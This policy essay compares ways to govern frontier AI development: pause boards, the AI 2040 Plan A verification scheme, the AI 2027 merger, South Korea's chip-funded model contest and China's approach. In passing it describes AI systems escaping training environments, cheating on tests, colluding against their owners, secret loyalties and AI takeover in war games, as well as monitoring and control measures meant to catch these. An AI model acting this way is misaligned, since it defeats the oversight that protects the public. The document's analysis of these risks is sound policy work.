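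Suppose an engineer notices during a training run that the model is trying to break out of its environment. The engineer, however junior, could have the run stopped by calling one designated person, who would have no contact with the model and so couldn't be persuaded by it. The engineer would have to justify the pause to the audit and risk teams within about an hour. If those teams found the threat credible, the matter would go to the board and a senior official within hours. Longer pauses would need approval from more senior people, and the board would make the final decision.

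To resume, the technical staff would have to give the board a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that continuing is acceptably safe. They would also need one before and after pretraining, before using the model inside the project, and before giving it access to more systems or data. Each time, they could proceed only if a supermajority of the board approved. Hastings-Woodhouse admits that nobody yet knows how to write a convincing safety case for models far more advanced than today's, and that her rules would therefore probably lead to long pauses.

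Congress would create the board by law and fill it mostly with civilian experts on catastrophic AI risks. She borrows the appointment method from the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees safety at nuclear weapons sites. The president nominates that board's five members, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to one party. That board can only make recommendations, so her closest model for binding power is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses nuclear power plants.

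The auditors would check whether the project followed its own rules and look for ways its safety methods might fail. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a special inspector general, like the one Congress created for the reconstruction of Afghanistan, because ordinary government auditors lack the technical knowledge. The people who estimate the risks would not help decide whether to accept them, because weighing risks against benefits could distort their estimates.

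Staff who disagreed with a safety decision could take their case to a panel of three experts outside their chain of command. They could stay anonymous by having a representative speak for them, and they could appeal. The panel would have to try to settle the dispute, whereas many government dissent channels only pass complaints along. Current law protects contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, which may be hard to prove for a new kind of AI risk. The law could instead protect anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely.

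Her clearest argument for one project is that it could apply one set of pause rules without the risk that a less careful American company would get ahead. But she acknowledges that if test results were unclear, fear of China might lead the project to take the risk of proceeding anyway. A verified cap on both countries would weaken that reason to proceed, so her rules are more likely to be followed under a cap than in the race she was writing about.

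### When the president wants to go ahead

In this design, the president alone can order a pause, but only the board can approve the next step. The hard case is when the board votes no and the president orders the project to continue.

The board would formally win a dispute with the president, but the president nominates its members, and the project's director and the guards at its data centers probably answer to the executive branch. A president who couldn't win a board vote could also try to replace the members. In 2025 Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general and a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the body on which Hastings-Woodhouse partly models her board.

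Congress could refuse to fund the project, but Harris and Harris recommend money that doesn't expire at the end of the year, so that budget disputes can't freeze it. They acknowledge that this would take some power away from Congress. Congress would lose more leverage if private investors also paid for the training runs. Courts are slow, and few people outside a secret project would know enough about it to sue.

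The project's staff might refuse to continue. Scientists on the Manhattan Project petitioned against using the bomb on Japan, and a panel of physicists advised the committee that considered the question, but neither group had the power to decide. A modern project that automated most of its research would depend on its staff even less. Harris and Harris heard that one person might eventually control a lab's most advanced work.

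A technical lock might do better than any of these. Belfield describes chips that would begin a large training run only after several parties had approved it cryptographically. If the board, a congressional committee and the body that administers the quota each held a key, the president could start such a run only by getting all three to agree or by breaking the system. Engineers still have to develop these chips and make them hard to tamper with. The lock would control only training, so the project could keep using the models it already had.

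International inspectors would notice if the project exceeded its quota, and the other countries in the agreement would have strong reason to object. But a dangerous run within the quota would look legal to the inspectors.

Hastings-Woodhouse limits the board to technical safety so that it doesn't become too powerful itself, and she treats the concentration of power as outside her paper's scope. Even a board that always got its way would therefore have no grounds to stop a model that passed every safety check and did exactly what the president asked, including helping with a coup.

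### One project or six audited companies

Oversight of separate companies is at a much earlier stage. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, so the companies may have to choose auditors a month before it is settled what the auditors should check. The deadlines come from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026).

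Companies that choose and pay their own auditors may choose lenient ones, and the companies' existing safeguards seem weak. A former OpenAI researcher told Harris and Harris that the function of the company's board was "to pretend to oversee the company", although some current employees disagreed. Their report also describes labs whose policy staff filter what the government hears, and researchers who want to talk to officials but aren't allowed to. Hastings-Woodhouse's proposed board would have its own access to people and data, and would be much better than these arrangements if it was independent.

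Merging the labs into one project would simplify only part of the inspectors' work. Under a fixed quota, a merger wouldn't change the number of chips, and at first they would stay in the same data centers, so inspectors who count compute would have about as much work as before. Those who judge whether the models are safe would save more work, because they would have only one management, one security system and one set of safety methods to learn. That saving matters if the country has only a few dozen people qualified to do the job.

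But if those few dozen people all inspect one project, its oversight depends on their independence. Suppose each audit team has a 20% chance of coming under the influence of the developer it audits. A single project then has a 20% chance of having no honest auditor. With six companies and six independent teams, there is almost no chance that every team is compromised, but a 74% chance that at least one is. Using several companies is therefore safer only if honest auditors at one can help expose trouble at another. If they can't, and one badly run lab is enough to cause a disaster, six companies with imperfect audits may be more dangerous than a single project with one.

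Inspectors could expose a company that hides problems by comparing it with others. If five companies report that their models often try to cheat on tests and the sixth says that its model never does, an inspector would know to investigate the sixth. Inspectors could also use other labs' methods to check a company's claim that a safety measure was too expensive. A single project's managers could say that their results were the best anybody could achieve, and no one outside would have a similar model to check them against. For comparisons to work, the government would have to require the same tests at every company, and should probably assign the auditors itself.

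A government can punish a company's failure without admitting one of its own, but if it owns the AI project, the officials who should expose a problem may work for the people who would be blamed for it. The US Atomic Energy Commission had this conflict of interest because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Congress abolished it in 1974 and gave regulation to a separate agency. A country that chose a single AI project could separate the two roles from the start and let the regulator release the project's compute a few months' worth at a time. An unsafe project would then run out of quota unless the regulator agreed to release more.

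## AI 2040: Plan A, a verified limit that keeps several companies

A regulator that releases a few months' worth of compute at a time could do the same for several companies. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 and usually known as Plan A, is the most detailed plan for controlling AI companies this way without merging them. In it, the United States and China agree to slow AI down together, inspect each other's data centers, and leave the existing companies in business.

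Plan A is a year-by-year story. The deal comes in 2029, when AI is about a year away from automating AI research, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The authors recommend this course but don't expect it to happen. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote the plan, said in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a podcast interview recorded that July, that the authors' estimates of the chance that governments will do something like Plan A range from 5% to 20%.

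### Tracing the chips and licensing the sites

The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, explains how the two countries would check on each other in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Only a few companies design advanced AI chips and only a few factories make them. The two governments would order those firms to ship only to licensed customers and send inspectors to make sure they did. Most existing chips sit in data centers too large and power-hungry to hide, and the governments could trace many of the others through sales records. *Introducing Plan A* estimates that governments could find 98.5% of existing chips.

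The chips would then go to licensed data centers that both countries could inspect. Alexander thinks the monitoring equipment would take a year or two to develop. Kokotajlo points out that governments could start without it by switching chips off and letting foreign inspectors confirm that the chips are cold. Those chips would earn nothing in the meantime. He expects the first equipment to cost less than $10 billion, and the monitoring to add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data center.

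AI 2040: Plan A would separate the data centers that serve customers from the sites where companies train models. The customer data centers would keep conversations private, and hardware modifications would prevent large training runs there. At the training sites, companies would publish logs of everything they ran, including their designs and training methods but not the model weights. This separation would also help a country that wanted a quota on frontier compute alone, because inspectors could count the chips at the training sites. That is much easier than sorting every job a company runs into capabilities research and everything else.

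A government could still hide the missing 1.5% of compute, but *AI 2040: Plan A* calculates that a secret project with that much would need more than ten years to reach runaway self-improvement. In the comments on Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* (2026), a defender of the plan's modeling put the chance of a secret project matching top human experts undetected before 2040 at about 10%. The same commenter put the chance of the deal collapsing or badly weakening by then at roughly 50%, so by those estimates a change of government threatens the plan more than a hidden data center does.

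### A ceiling on capability and a ration of compute

Plan A mainly limits how capable a model may be. The two governments agree on a ceiling and raise it at the same time and rate. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek continue to train and sell models. In the mid-2030s the governments stop raising the ceiling at about the level of the best human experts, and they hold it there until researchers, with a great deal of help from AI, have worked out how to make smarter systems safe.

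A merger of all the American labs would therefore have to stop at the same ceiling as DeepSeek. Extra compute might help the merged lab reach each new level sooner or serve more customers, but it would lose most of its lead whenever the other labs reached the ceiling.

The governments in the scenario also ration compute, although Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that this isn't one of the plan's core principles. In the 2030s, AI and robots make the economy grow so fast that worried countries limit growth to about one doubling a year. They use a form of cap-and-trade on compute and robots, in which a government fixes the total and companies trade permits within it. The revenue pays for a dividend to every citizen. Ordinary computers would be exempt at first, but *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, another post on Alexander's blog, notes that the rationing might have to cover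 consumer chips too if their production seemed likely to double.

Neither Kokotajlo's interview nor Alexander's introduction gives a formula for dividing the compute among companies. Because the system raises so much money, companies presumably have to buy many of their permits, which would favor rich companies. But a total that doubles every year is much easier on newcomers than a fixed quota. Each year officials would issue as many new permits as already existed, so they could admit a new lab without taking chips from anyone. A company that began with 20% of the country's compute and bought no more would have 10% after a year and 5% after two.

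Tom Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's paper on centralizing, thinks it is dangerous to let compute pile up like this. If the deal collapsed, companies would resume the race with far more chips than before. Plan A's safeguard is to build new data centers so that the rival country could disable or seize them if the deal broke down. Davidson would prefer to let algorithms improve while limiting chips, which is close to a fixed national quota.

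Kokotajlo calls this a reasonable alternative but prefers growth in compute for several reasons. One is that a government can destroy chips, but nobody can uninvent an algorithm. He also suspects that new kinds of AI are more likely than bigger versions of existing ones to break the methods that keep AI safe. Finally, a safe method might use ten times as much compute as a dangerous one, and developers could have that much to spare after a year or two of growth but not under a fixed total.

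That last point supports pooling compute under a fixed quota. If efficiency improves 10× a year, adopting a safety method that needs ten times as much compute sets a developer back by a year. Merging five equal labs would give a national project five times the compute of each, which makes up about eight months of that delay, so the project could adopt the method and lose only about four months. This would work only if its managers were willing to use the extra compute for safety.

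The AI Futures Project has also run about 100 war games, in which people play governments, companies and AI systems. About ten began with the United States and China already willing to try something like Plan A, and these went much better on average. But roughly two of them went wrong after the players limited how much compute went into AI development without being able to see what developers did with it. The players kept tightening the limit, and after several years they had learned little about making AI safe, partly because few people could work with the models. A new American administration then lifted the limit, developers rushed to superintelligence, and the AI took over. The people who ran these games already favored transparency, so the games prove little, but they show how a compute quota without transparency could waste the extra time it provides.

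### Oversight without a merger

Plan A would provide much of the oversight and security that people want from a single national project, while keeping the companies separate.

In principle, the ceiling would let the country pause without merging the companies, because every company would have to stop at the same level. New training sites would all meet one demanding security standard, with tight limits on what could leave the building. A thief then couldn't simply pick the company with the weakest defenses, though a flaw in the standard would expose them all.

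Plan A might allow better inspection than a merger, because academics, foreign governments and rival companies could all read the training logs as they appeared. Kokotajlo compares this to a court with a lawyer on each side. A company that wants approval for a new method will argue that it is safe, and its competitors have a strong incentive to show the regulator that it isn't. He also worries that a company audited only once a month could misbehave between visits.

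Publishing the logs would also make it harder to build secret loyalties into a model. If a chief executive or a president ordered a company to train a model to obey one person, experts in several countries could look for signs of that training in the data.

The scenario also has AI systems from different companies monitor one another as they work and report suspicious behavior to people. A merged lab could train several models for this purpose, but the same staff would build them all, so they would probably share more mistakes than models from different companies.

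Requiring labs to publish their results would also weaken the economic case for pooling, because they would duplicate fewer of one another's experiments. They would have less reason to race for a new algorithm, since competitors could copy it almost immediately. A company would still gain from being first, but probably for weeks rather than years.

Publishing methods has a drawback that the plan's supporters don't stress enough. As companies copy one another's methods, their models become more alike. If five companies all train with the best published method, their models might share a hidden flaw, which would make them poor guards of one another. A commenter on Mowshowitz's post raised the worst case, in which a data center's many AIs all have bad goals and work together against their owners. A regulator that cared about this would have to reward companies for using different methods.

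Companies would also hate publishing their training methods, which they regard as among their most valuable secrets. Kokotajlo doesn't expect them to do it unless governments force them to. The United States would give up its lead in algorithms, although it would keep more compute than China under the deal. Kokotajlo thinks this concession is smaller than it looks because Chinese intelligence is probably stealing the algorithms already.

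Some of Kokotajlo's coauthors thought full publication would be nice to have, but that more ordinary auditing would probably be enough. When asked which part of the plan was least likely to happen, Kokotajlo picked full publication. This weakens Plan A as an argument against a national project, because so much of its advantage in oversight depends on full publication. With only private auditors, oversight of several companies would again rely on six inspection teams that might each be weak or captured.

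### The merger in *AI 2027*

The group's previous scenario, *AI 2027* (2025), deals with rival companies very differently. It follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company whose competitors are three to nine months behind. In one of the scenario's two endings, OpenBrain discovers that its most advanced AI is working against it and slows down to build a safer one.

Slowing down shrinks OpenBrain's lead over China, where the government has already merged the leading labs. The US president therefore uses the Defense Production Act to shut down the AGI projects of five trailing American companies and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. Its share of the world's AI compute rises from 20% to 50%. If efficiency improves 10× a year, 2.5× as much compute is equivalent to about five months of progress, which is enough to offset a short delay.

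In the story, the merger keeps AI under human control but leaves very few people in charge of it. 80,000 Hours sums up the scenario's two outcomes as human extinction and an irreversible concentration of power, and the merger leads to the second. The authors weren't recommending it. Mowshowitz reads this ending as a desperate last attempt, written to show that survival was possible in theory.

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain needs its rivals' compute because it has to make AI safe while staying ahead of China. Under Plan A, China slows down too, so an American company can take an extra six months over safety without losing the lead to a Chinese one. A cap on the United States alone would leave the US government in much the same position as in *AI 2027*.

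Having several companies doesn't help much if they are still racing. In one of the war games, AI systems at several companies warned everyone they could that they probably couldn't make the next generation safe, and recommended a pause. Competition could hardly have produced a better warning, since it came from several developers' systems. The chief executives told the systems to go faster, each arguing that the others would win otherwise, and there was no rule that would stop all the companies at once. A single project might have listened, unless it was racing a foreign one.

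### What governments would keep

The companies in Plan A own their models and compete for customers, but governments license the data centers, decide who may receive new chips, set the ceiling, and limit how fast total compute can grow. As a last resort, each government can also destroy the other's newest computers. This would give companies a strong reason to care how the others behave, because a foreign government that lost patience with one American company might disable data centers used by all of them.

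Under Plan A, each country would regulate its own companies, and the agreement would mainly let the other countries see what it was allowing. Some critics object that the plan amounts to a global regulator with dangerous power. Kokotajlo calls this a misunderstanding and says it frustrates him more than any other.

Suppose a Chinese company begins work on AI that learns on the job, and American officials think the method would make existing safety techniques useless. If the Chinese regulator refuses to stop the work, the United States can complain, offer something in return, or threaten tariffs. It would destroy compute only if it thought the danger was worse than the enormous damage China's retaliation would do to the American economy. Kokotajlo expects this process to be messy at first but hopes it will become more formal over time.

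The plan has no single regulator, but it also has no settled way to resolve disputes. Friedman (2026) argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that two rivals who both fear AI would still have to agree on who should set the capability thresholds and who should inspect sites linked to the military. Some of the critics Mowshowitz surveyed also doubt that China would sign a deal that kept it permanently behind in compute. Kokotajlo replies that the exact terms are open to bargaining. That is reasonable for a first draft, but each country's compute allowance is likely to be one of the hardest terms to agree on.

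A more basic complaint is that Plan A depends on unusually wise government. Alexander acknowledges that the United States makes only good decisions in the story, while other countries follow their interests. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who helped critique drafts, later objected in the essay *Selective Optimism* that readers can't easily tell the goals from the forecasts. A supplement published in response separates the two. *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, from the same writers, includes reforms of the US government, from easier hiring of technical staff to constitutional amendments.

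Kokotajlo's greatest fear is that a regulator will approve a dangerous system believing it is safe, probably in the first few years. He puts the chance of total catastrophe at around 15% even if governments carry out the plan. He argues that anyone who builds superintelligence has this problem, and that Plan A gives regulators more time and better information than the alternatives. He thinks people who expect regulators to fail anyway should support a complete shutdown.

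This defense works better against a national project than against a shutdown, because officials running a single project would face the same technical questions with fewer outside experts to correct them. But officials who oversee five companies have more decisions to get wrong, so Plan A's open arguments would have to make each decision much safer to compensate.

A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement complained that the scenario ignores a likely political response, a US government takeover of the AI companies. The reader cited public dislike of the companies and the Defense Production Act, and doubted that a government convinced of the danger would leave superintelligence in private hands. Plan A would make a takeover less necessary, since officials could see and stop dangerous work without owning the companies. But it would also make a takeover easier, because the government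 would know where every chip was and could withdraw a company's license.

The same powers would help a president who wanted to become a dictator. Kokotajlo argues that Plan A is still much better than a race, because no company or country could gain a huge secret lead, and people could see what values developers were training into the models. He admits that these safeguards aren't enough. In one war game, developers made AI do what people wanted, and the American president used it to become a dictator and divided the world with Xi Jinping.

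Kokotajlo suggests giving the Supreme Court or a congressional committee oversight of the president's decisions on AI, but he hasn't worked out the details. For example, the government might need a committee's approval to withdraw a company's license. Without such protection, five companies that depend on one president for their chips might not be independent in practice.

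## South Korea: five teams on state-funded chips, cut round by round

The companies in Plan A would depend on their government for chips, as several South Korean AI labs already do, at least in part. Since August 2025, the country's science ministry has run the Independent AI Foundation Model project, a contest to build large general-purpose models at home. The ministry gives rival teams state-funded chips, scores their models about every six months, and drops the weakest. The project is a real example of a government splitting scarce compute first and concentrating it later, although the limit is a budget rather than a treaty, and companies may buy more chips with their own money.

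### Fifteen applicants, five teams

Fifteen consortia applied. The ministry cut them to ten after reviewing written applications and to five after presentations (Inven Global's *Naver Cloud, UpStage, SK Telecom, NC AI and LG AI Research*). The five winning teams were led by Naver Cloud, part of the company that runs the country's big web portal; the telephone company SK Telecom; LG AI Research; NC AI, which belongs to a games company; and Upstage, a startup. The budget was 200 billion won, or about $150 million (The Asia Business Daily's *Five Leading Consortiums, Including Naver and LG, Selected*). One team was to be eliminated every six months until two remained.

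Each team was to receive 10 billion won in shared datasets and 2.8 billion won to collect its own data, according to Particle.news' *South Korea Selects Five Consortia for Sovereign AI Foundation Model Project*. Chips were so scarce that two contestants, SK Telecom and Naver Cloud, were to supply leased chips to the other three until early 2026. The models had to reach 95% of the performance of the best systems released anywhere in the previous six months, so the target would change as new systems came out.

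In both rounds so far, benchmarks have counted for 40 of the 100 points, a panel of outside experts for 35, and people who tried the models for 25.

### January 2026: what counts as building your own model

The ministry announced the first results on January 15, 2026. LG came first in all three categories. The ministry had planned to cut one team but cut two. NC AI's scores were too low (Venture Square's *Naver and NCsoft were eliminated in the first round*). Naver Cloud failed the independence test because of the weights in its model's encoder, a component that turns input into numbers the rest of the model can process (Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea's Sovereign AI Project*, 2026).

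The teams had promised to build their models "from scratch", but people in the industry disagreed about what that meant. A developer can borrow a published design, the trained weights of one component, or a whole model that it then trains further. Naver's case showed that a team could fail for borrowing far less than a whole model.

A government that fears losing access to foreign technology has a reason to be strict about this. But strictness uses up compute, because every team has to train components that already exist. If a country under a quota mainly wanted good models from few chips, it might instead make its labs share components.

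Eliminating two teams left the ministry one team short, so it opened a second-chance round that even the two losers could enter. Both declined, as did the internet company Kakao. The Financial News reported in *Backlash after 'Team Korea AI' loses in first round* (2026) that many in the industry thought the harm from losing again would outweigh the benefit of another attempt. The ministry gave the place to Motif Technologies, a startup it had turned down in August 2025.

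### August 2026: the top benchmark score goes out

Motif's roughly 30 developers used some 700 state-funded chips to build a model in five months. It has 314 billion parameters, of which about 13 billion are active at a time (Seo, 2026, *Motif enters the global top three for open-source AI*). On August 13 the final version, Motif 3, scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests of knowledge, reasoning, coding and practical work. Upstage scored 37, SK Telecom 35 and LG, the winner of the first round, 31 (Seo, 2026). Motif 3 had the highest score of any model from outside the United States and China.

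Motif and LG were both still far from the frontier. The leading American models scored between 61 and 63 at the time, and meeting the ministry's 95% target would have required a score above 57 (Money Today's *Second round of the extended match* (2026)). Motif's score was about three-quarters of the top score, and LG's was about half.

Five days later the ministry eliminated Motif. It then published the best and average score for each part of the evaluation, which Seo (2026), in *Detailed second-round scores released*, set out:

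| Part of the evaluation | Maximum | Best score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | 25 | 11.9 (Motif) | 9.48 |
| Tests by a state agency | 15 | 13.4 (SK Telecom) | 13.05 |
| Ten outside experts | 35 | 29.5 (LG) | 28.75 |
| 49 heads of AI startups | 15 | 11.6 (SK Telecom) | 10.53 |
| 185 members of the public | 10 | 7.6 (LG) | 7.03 |

Motif's total was 65.8, while the other three teams averaged just under 70. Motif had the highest benchmark score, 24.6, and the lowest user score, 14.1 (Lee Na-yeon (2026), in *Will the third evaluation go "blind"?*). That leaves 27.1 for the experts' score, which must also have been the lowest, because the ministry put the gap between first and last in that category at 2.4 points.

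The scoring weights mattered a great deal. Motif's 16-point lead over LG on the index shrank to about four points in the contest. Without the user scores, Motif would have slightly beaten the average of the other three, so one of them would have come last instead. The vice minister in charge, Ryu Je-myung, maintained that no single category was decisive and that the panel of ordinary citizens hadn't changed the outcome (Ahn (2026), in *120 billion won in GPU support for three "national AI" teams*).

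The users also knew which company had made each model. The ministry had decided against hiding the names because it thought people could identify a model from its answers anyway. The ministry may be right, but Motif objected, with good reason, since it is a little-known startup competing with LG and SK Telecom. In November a state-backed standards body began looking for chips to run a blind evaluation before the third round. It ruled out any cloud run by a contestant or its affiliates.

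The ministry's decision can be defended on two grounds. Benchmarks reward developers who tune their models to the test, although Artificial Analysis was asked to check and found no sign of systematic memorization. A government paying for models also wants people to use them. Ryu said Motif's technology was outstanding but its model was harder to put to use, while the ministry credited SK Telecom with large commercial deployments and Upstage with its links to the portal Daum (Lee (2026), in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*). But some of this measures how many customers a company can reach, which is a poor guide to what it would do with more chips.

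Lee Seung-hyun, an adjunct professor at Gachon University, proposed replacing impressions of usability with measurements anyone could reproduce, such as response time and the cost of serving a model. He also wanted foreign indexes to count for no more than 20 to 30% of the evaluation, arguing that otherwise the national budget would be spent on raising a model's rank on a foreign leaderboard (Seo (2026), in *How should the third evaluation work?*).

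A country that accepted a cap for safety reasons would need quite different scoring. The state agency's tests were worth 15 points and covered seven subjects, two of which were safety and reliability. The average score was within half a point of the best, so the tests can have had very little influence on which teams stayed. The experts credited LG with managing risks, but a team with a careless lab and a popular product could still have done well.

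### What two rounds revealed, and what they cost

In August 2025 the ministry couldn't have known that a startup it rejected would build the highest-scoring model, or that LG, which led every category in January 2026, would have the lowest index score of the four that August. The two rounds used different tests, and LG says its progress looked slower than it was because it was greatly enlarging its model. Even so, if the ministry had given all its chips to the January winner, it would have backed the team that did worst on the main international comparison seven months later.

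This is good evidence for starting with several teams, and it fits the general case for parallel research. It is also a reason to be wary of elimination, because if rankings change that much between rounds, a ministry that drops the last-placed team each time may well drop one that would have won.

Motif got no special help after it left. The three remaining teams went from about 768 Nvidia B200 chips each to about 1,000 each, which cost about 40 billion won per team to rent for six months. The total barely changed, from about 3,072 chips across four teams to about 3,000 across three, so in effect the remaining teams took over Motif's share. The comparison is rough because teams had different kinds of chips in earlier stages (Han, 2026, *Three-way race begins as teams get 3,000 B200s*).

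That makes it possible to estimate how much of a fixed quota would go to teams that are later eliminated. Suppose the quota is the same in every round and the remaining teams share it equally, with five teams in the first round, four in the second and three in the third. By the time two teams are left, those two will have used 52% of the compute and the eliminated teams 48%.

A losing team's model may still be useful, because the ministry favored applicants who would let other companies use their models commercially, and rivals can learn from it. But comparing approaches through six months of full-scale development takes a lot of compute. Smaller trials would take less, though they might miss an approach that works only at scale.

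Losing teams also take their experience with them. Ahn Kwang-seob, an adjunct professor at Sejong University, argued that what happened to the eliminated teams in the following six months would show whether the ministry cared about the wider industry. Naver Cloud, one of the eliminated teams, beat SK Telecom to a separate state project for a cybersecurity model in September 2026, The Korea Times (2026) reported.

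### From 1,000 chips to 10,000

By the time the ministry cut Motif, it doubted that dividing chips among several teams could ever produce a frontier model. Ryu said officials had asked companies and experts whether they could catch up if the contest continued with more chips. They agreed that the country had to concentrate its resources (Ahn (2026), in *Vice Minister Ryu: the contest will continue, with a new push for frontier AI*). The companies stood to gain from a bigger program, though each also risked being left out of it.

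The result is a second project, called Frontier AI. In October the ministry planned to invest 4.7 trillion won ($3.48 billion), more than twenty times the original contest's budget. About 3.9 trillion would buy 10,000 of Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips, and 800 billion would buy training data. Private investors would match the state's money (Nam (2026), in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*). On December 2 parliament passed a budget with 4.6 trillion won for a top-level model (Kim (2026), in *Industry says buying and using Korean AI matters too*). Ryu thinks matching the American giants is unrealistic and is aiming for a model close to the best Chinese ones.

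The original contest continues, with a third evaluation due around February 2027 that will reduce the three teams to two. Each finalist is to have 1,000 chips throughout 2027. The two teams may join the frontier project or adapt their models to particular industries.

The ministry first considered giving the frontier project to those two finalists. The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, told parliament that it decided against this because a jump from 1,000 chips per company to more than 10,000 would have looked like favoritism (Seo (2026), in *Bae: frontier AI was not a presidential order*). The ministry chose an open call that companies outside the contest can enter, and plans to pick the recipient at about the same time as the finalists (Lee Na-yeon (2026), in *Government to open 4.7-trillion-won "Frontier AI" call in December*).

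So the eighteen-month elimination contest won't necessarily decide who gets most of the compute. That is fairer to Naver and Motif, but it weakens the case for holding the contest, since teams competed partly in the hope of what came next. Ryu has said the finalists may deserve some priority, as long as it doesn't distort the choice.

The state would invest by buying shares, perhaps in a new company that several developers jointly own. An opposition lawmaker, Park Jeong-ha, warned that creating a company with 16 trillion won of public and private capital could amount to granting a monopoly privilege. Bae replied that the government hadn't settled on a structure. Shares would let the public profit if the project succeeds, but the government would also have a financial interest in one developer while still scoring and supplying others.

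### If the teams could buy no other chips

South Korea is concentrating its compute mostly by buying more chips. Merging the three remaining teams would have created a lab with 3,000 chips, three times as many as each team has now. The frontier project will have 10,000 newer chips, and the finalists can keep theirs. Under a binding national quota, the country couldn't add those 10,000 chips, so it could concentrate its compute only by merging the teams.

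Elimination would also be much harsher if the quota covered all frontier training, because a team that lost its share would have to stop building frontier models. Naver Cloud lost its place in the contest but kept its own data centers and went on to win other work. Under such a quota, an eliminated team's researchers would probably join the surviving labs or go abroad, and there might be nobody left to enter a second-chance round a few months later.

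Newcomers would have a similar problem. Motif could keep developing its technology after the ministry turned it down, and was ready when a place opened. A country with a full quota would have to set some compute aside for labs it hadn't chosen. Ko Byoung-chul, a computer scientist at Keimyung University, has proposed that the Korean government publish early its rules for distributing the chips it is buying, and reserve a fixed number for small companies and universities.

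The rules would need more legal protection. In one year the Korean ministry cut two teams instead of the planned one, added a new team, brought in a panel of citizens, and raised the points for independence and practical use. Some of these changes were sensible responses to criticism, but a company whose survival as a frontier lab depended on the score would fight each of them in court or through allies in parliament. The law would have to fix the criteria before a round began and let an eliminated team appeal before its chips went to anyone else.

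Bae now wants to move away from elimination altogether. He wrote in September that there weren't enough chips when the ministry designed the contest, but that public and private investment has since grown. He argued that the government should therefore focus less on whom to cut and more on helping more teams develop (Seo). A country under a full quota couldn't count on that growth.

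## China: the case for national concentration and the practice of many labs

China's labs have faced something closer to a quota than South Korea's labs have. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them, so Chinese labs can't end a shortage with money alone. China also has a tradition of concentrating national effort on strategic technology, and its government is strong enough to order the labs to merge. It hasn't ordered a merger, and its officials mostly want to concentrate things other than the labs.

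### The whole-nation system, old and new

The classic example is the nuclear program. In *Practice, characteristics, and implications of national science and technology system*, Jiang (2025) describes five "front armies" that developed China's nuclear weapons and nuclear submarine: industrial ministries, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, universities, defense institutes and local organizations. They worked toward the same goals but were never a single laboratory.

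Chinese writers call this way of working the whole-nation system. Li and Yu (2023), of Fudan University, write that its great projects usually had one clear goal, a clearly responsible person or organization, and managers who could spend without worrying about cost. They put the Manhattan and Apollo programs in the same category. Since 2015 the Communist Party has called for a "new whole-nation system" that would work in a market economy. Li and Yu think the new system is hard to design because past experience offers few suitable models.

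Building AI models doesn't fit the old pattern well. Developers don't agree on what the finished product would be, several companies are trying to make it, and a country short of chips has to use them efficiently.

### What Xi and the planners want to concentrate

In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the party's senior leadership, to use the new whole-nation system for AI. According to the state news agency Xinhua's summary, *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), he wanted the country to concentrate on mastering "high-end microchips and foundational software", and he called for stronger basic research and overall planning for computing infrastructure. But he said companies should lead innovation, and the summary includes nothing about merging them.

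Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, wrote about the session in the *Forum* of DigiChina, a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy. She said Beijing had chosen to widen access to compute and data instead of backing "handpicked AGI champions". Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), noted in the same forum that the summary never mentions AGI or even large language models. The expert who lectured the Politburo specialized in computer vision.

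Officials worry about duplication, but mainly among local governments. Xi complained in July 2025 that new local projects were always in the same few fields, including AI and computing power. Bloomberg Law's *Xi Questions Local Officials on EV, AI Plans in Rare Rebuke* (2025) quotes him as asking, "Should every province in the country be developing industries in these areas?" The next month Zhang Kailin, an official at the National Development and Reform Commission, the main planning agency, promised to avoid "disorderly competition". Fortune (2025) linked both warnings to electric vehicles, where too many factories had helped push prices down.

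Zhang wanted each province to specialize in its own strengths. At the same briefing, the agency promised more support for private "dark horses", probably meaning startups like DeepSeek. It also said it would keep issuing vouchers that subsidize companies' use of compute, the South China Morning Post reported. The vouchers would make little sense if the government wanted a single developer.

Despite the warnings, the central government couldn't easily persuade even its own provinces to stay out of a fashionable industry. A year later Trivium China (2026), a consultancy, found that all 31 provinces named AI as a priority. Some are specializing, as Zhang wanted. Guizhou presents itself as a cheap place for computing, and Inner Mongolia wants to lead in "green computing".

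### Industry complaints about too many models

The complaint of Robin Li, chief executive of the search company Baidu, was much closer to the case for pooling. In November 2023 he called the repeated development of foundation models "a huge waste of social resources", according to the South China Morning Post. He said China needed a million applications but not 100 big models. ThePrint reported that he also said in the speech that companies and even cities were stocking up on chips to train models from scratch. Li cited a count of 238 models released by Chinese developers by October, up from 79 in June. Tom's Hardware reported that he was still making the complaint in July 2024.

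He had a point, since most of those 238 models probably repeated work others had already done. But Baidu had its own large model, and a rule that allowed only a few would have protected it from newer rivals. If officials had chosen that November which companies could continue, they might well have left out DeepSeek, which was only a few months old and later drew more attention to Chinese AI than any other company.

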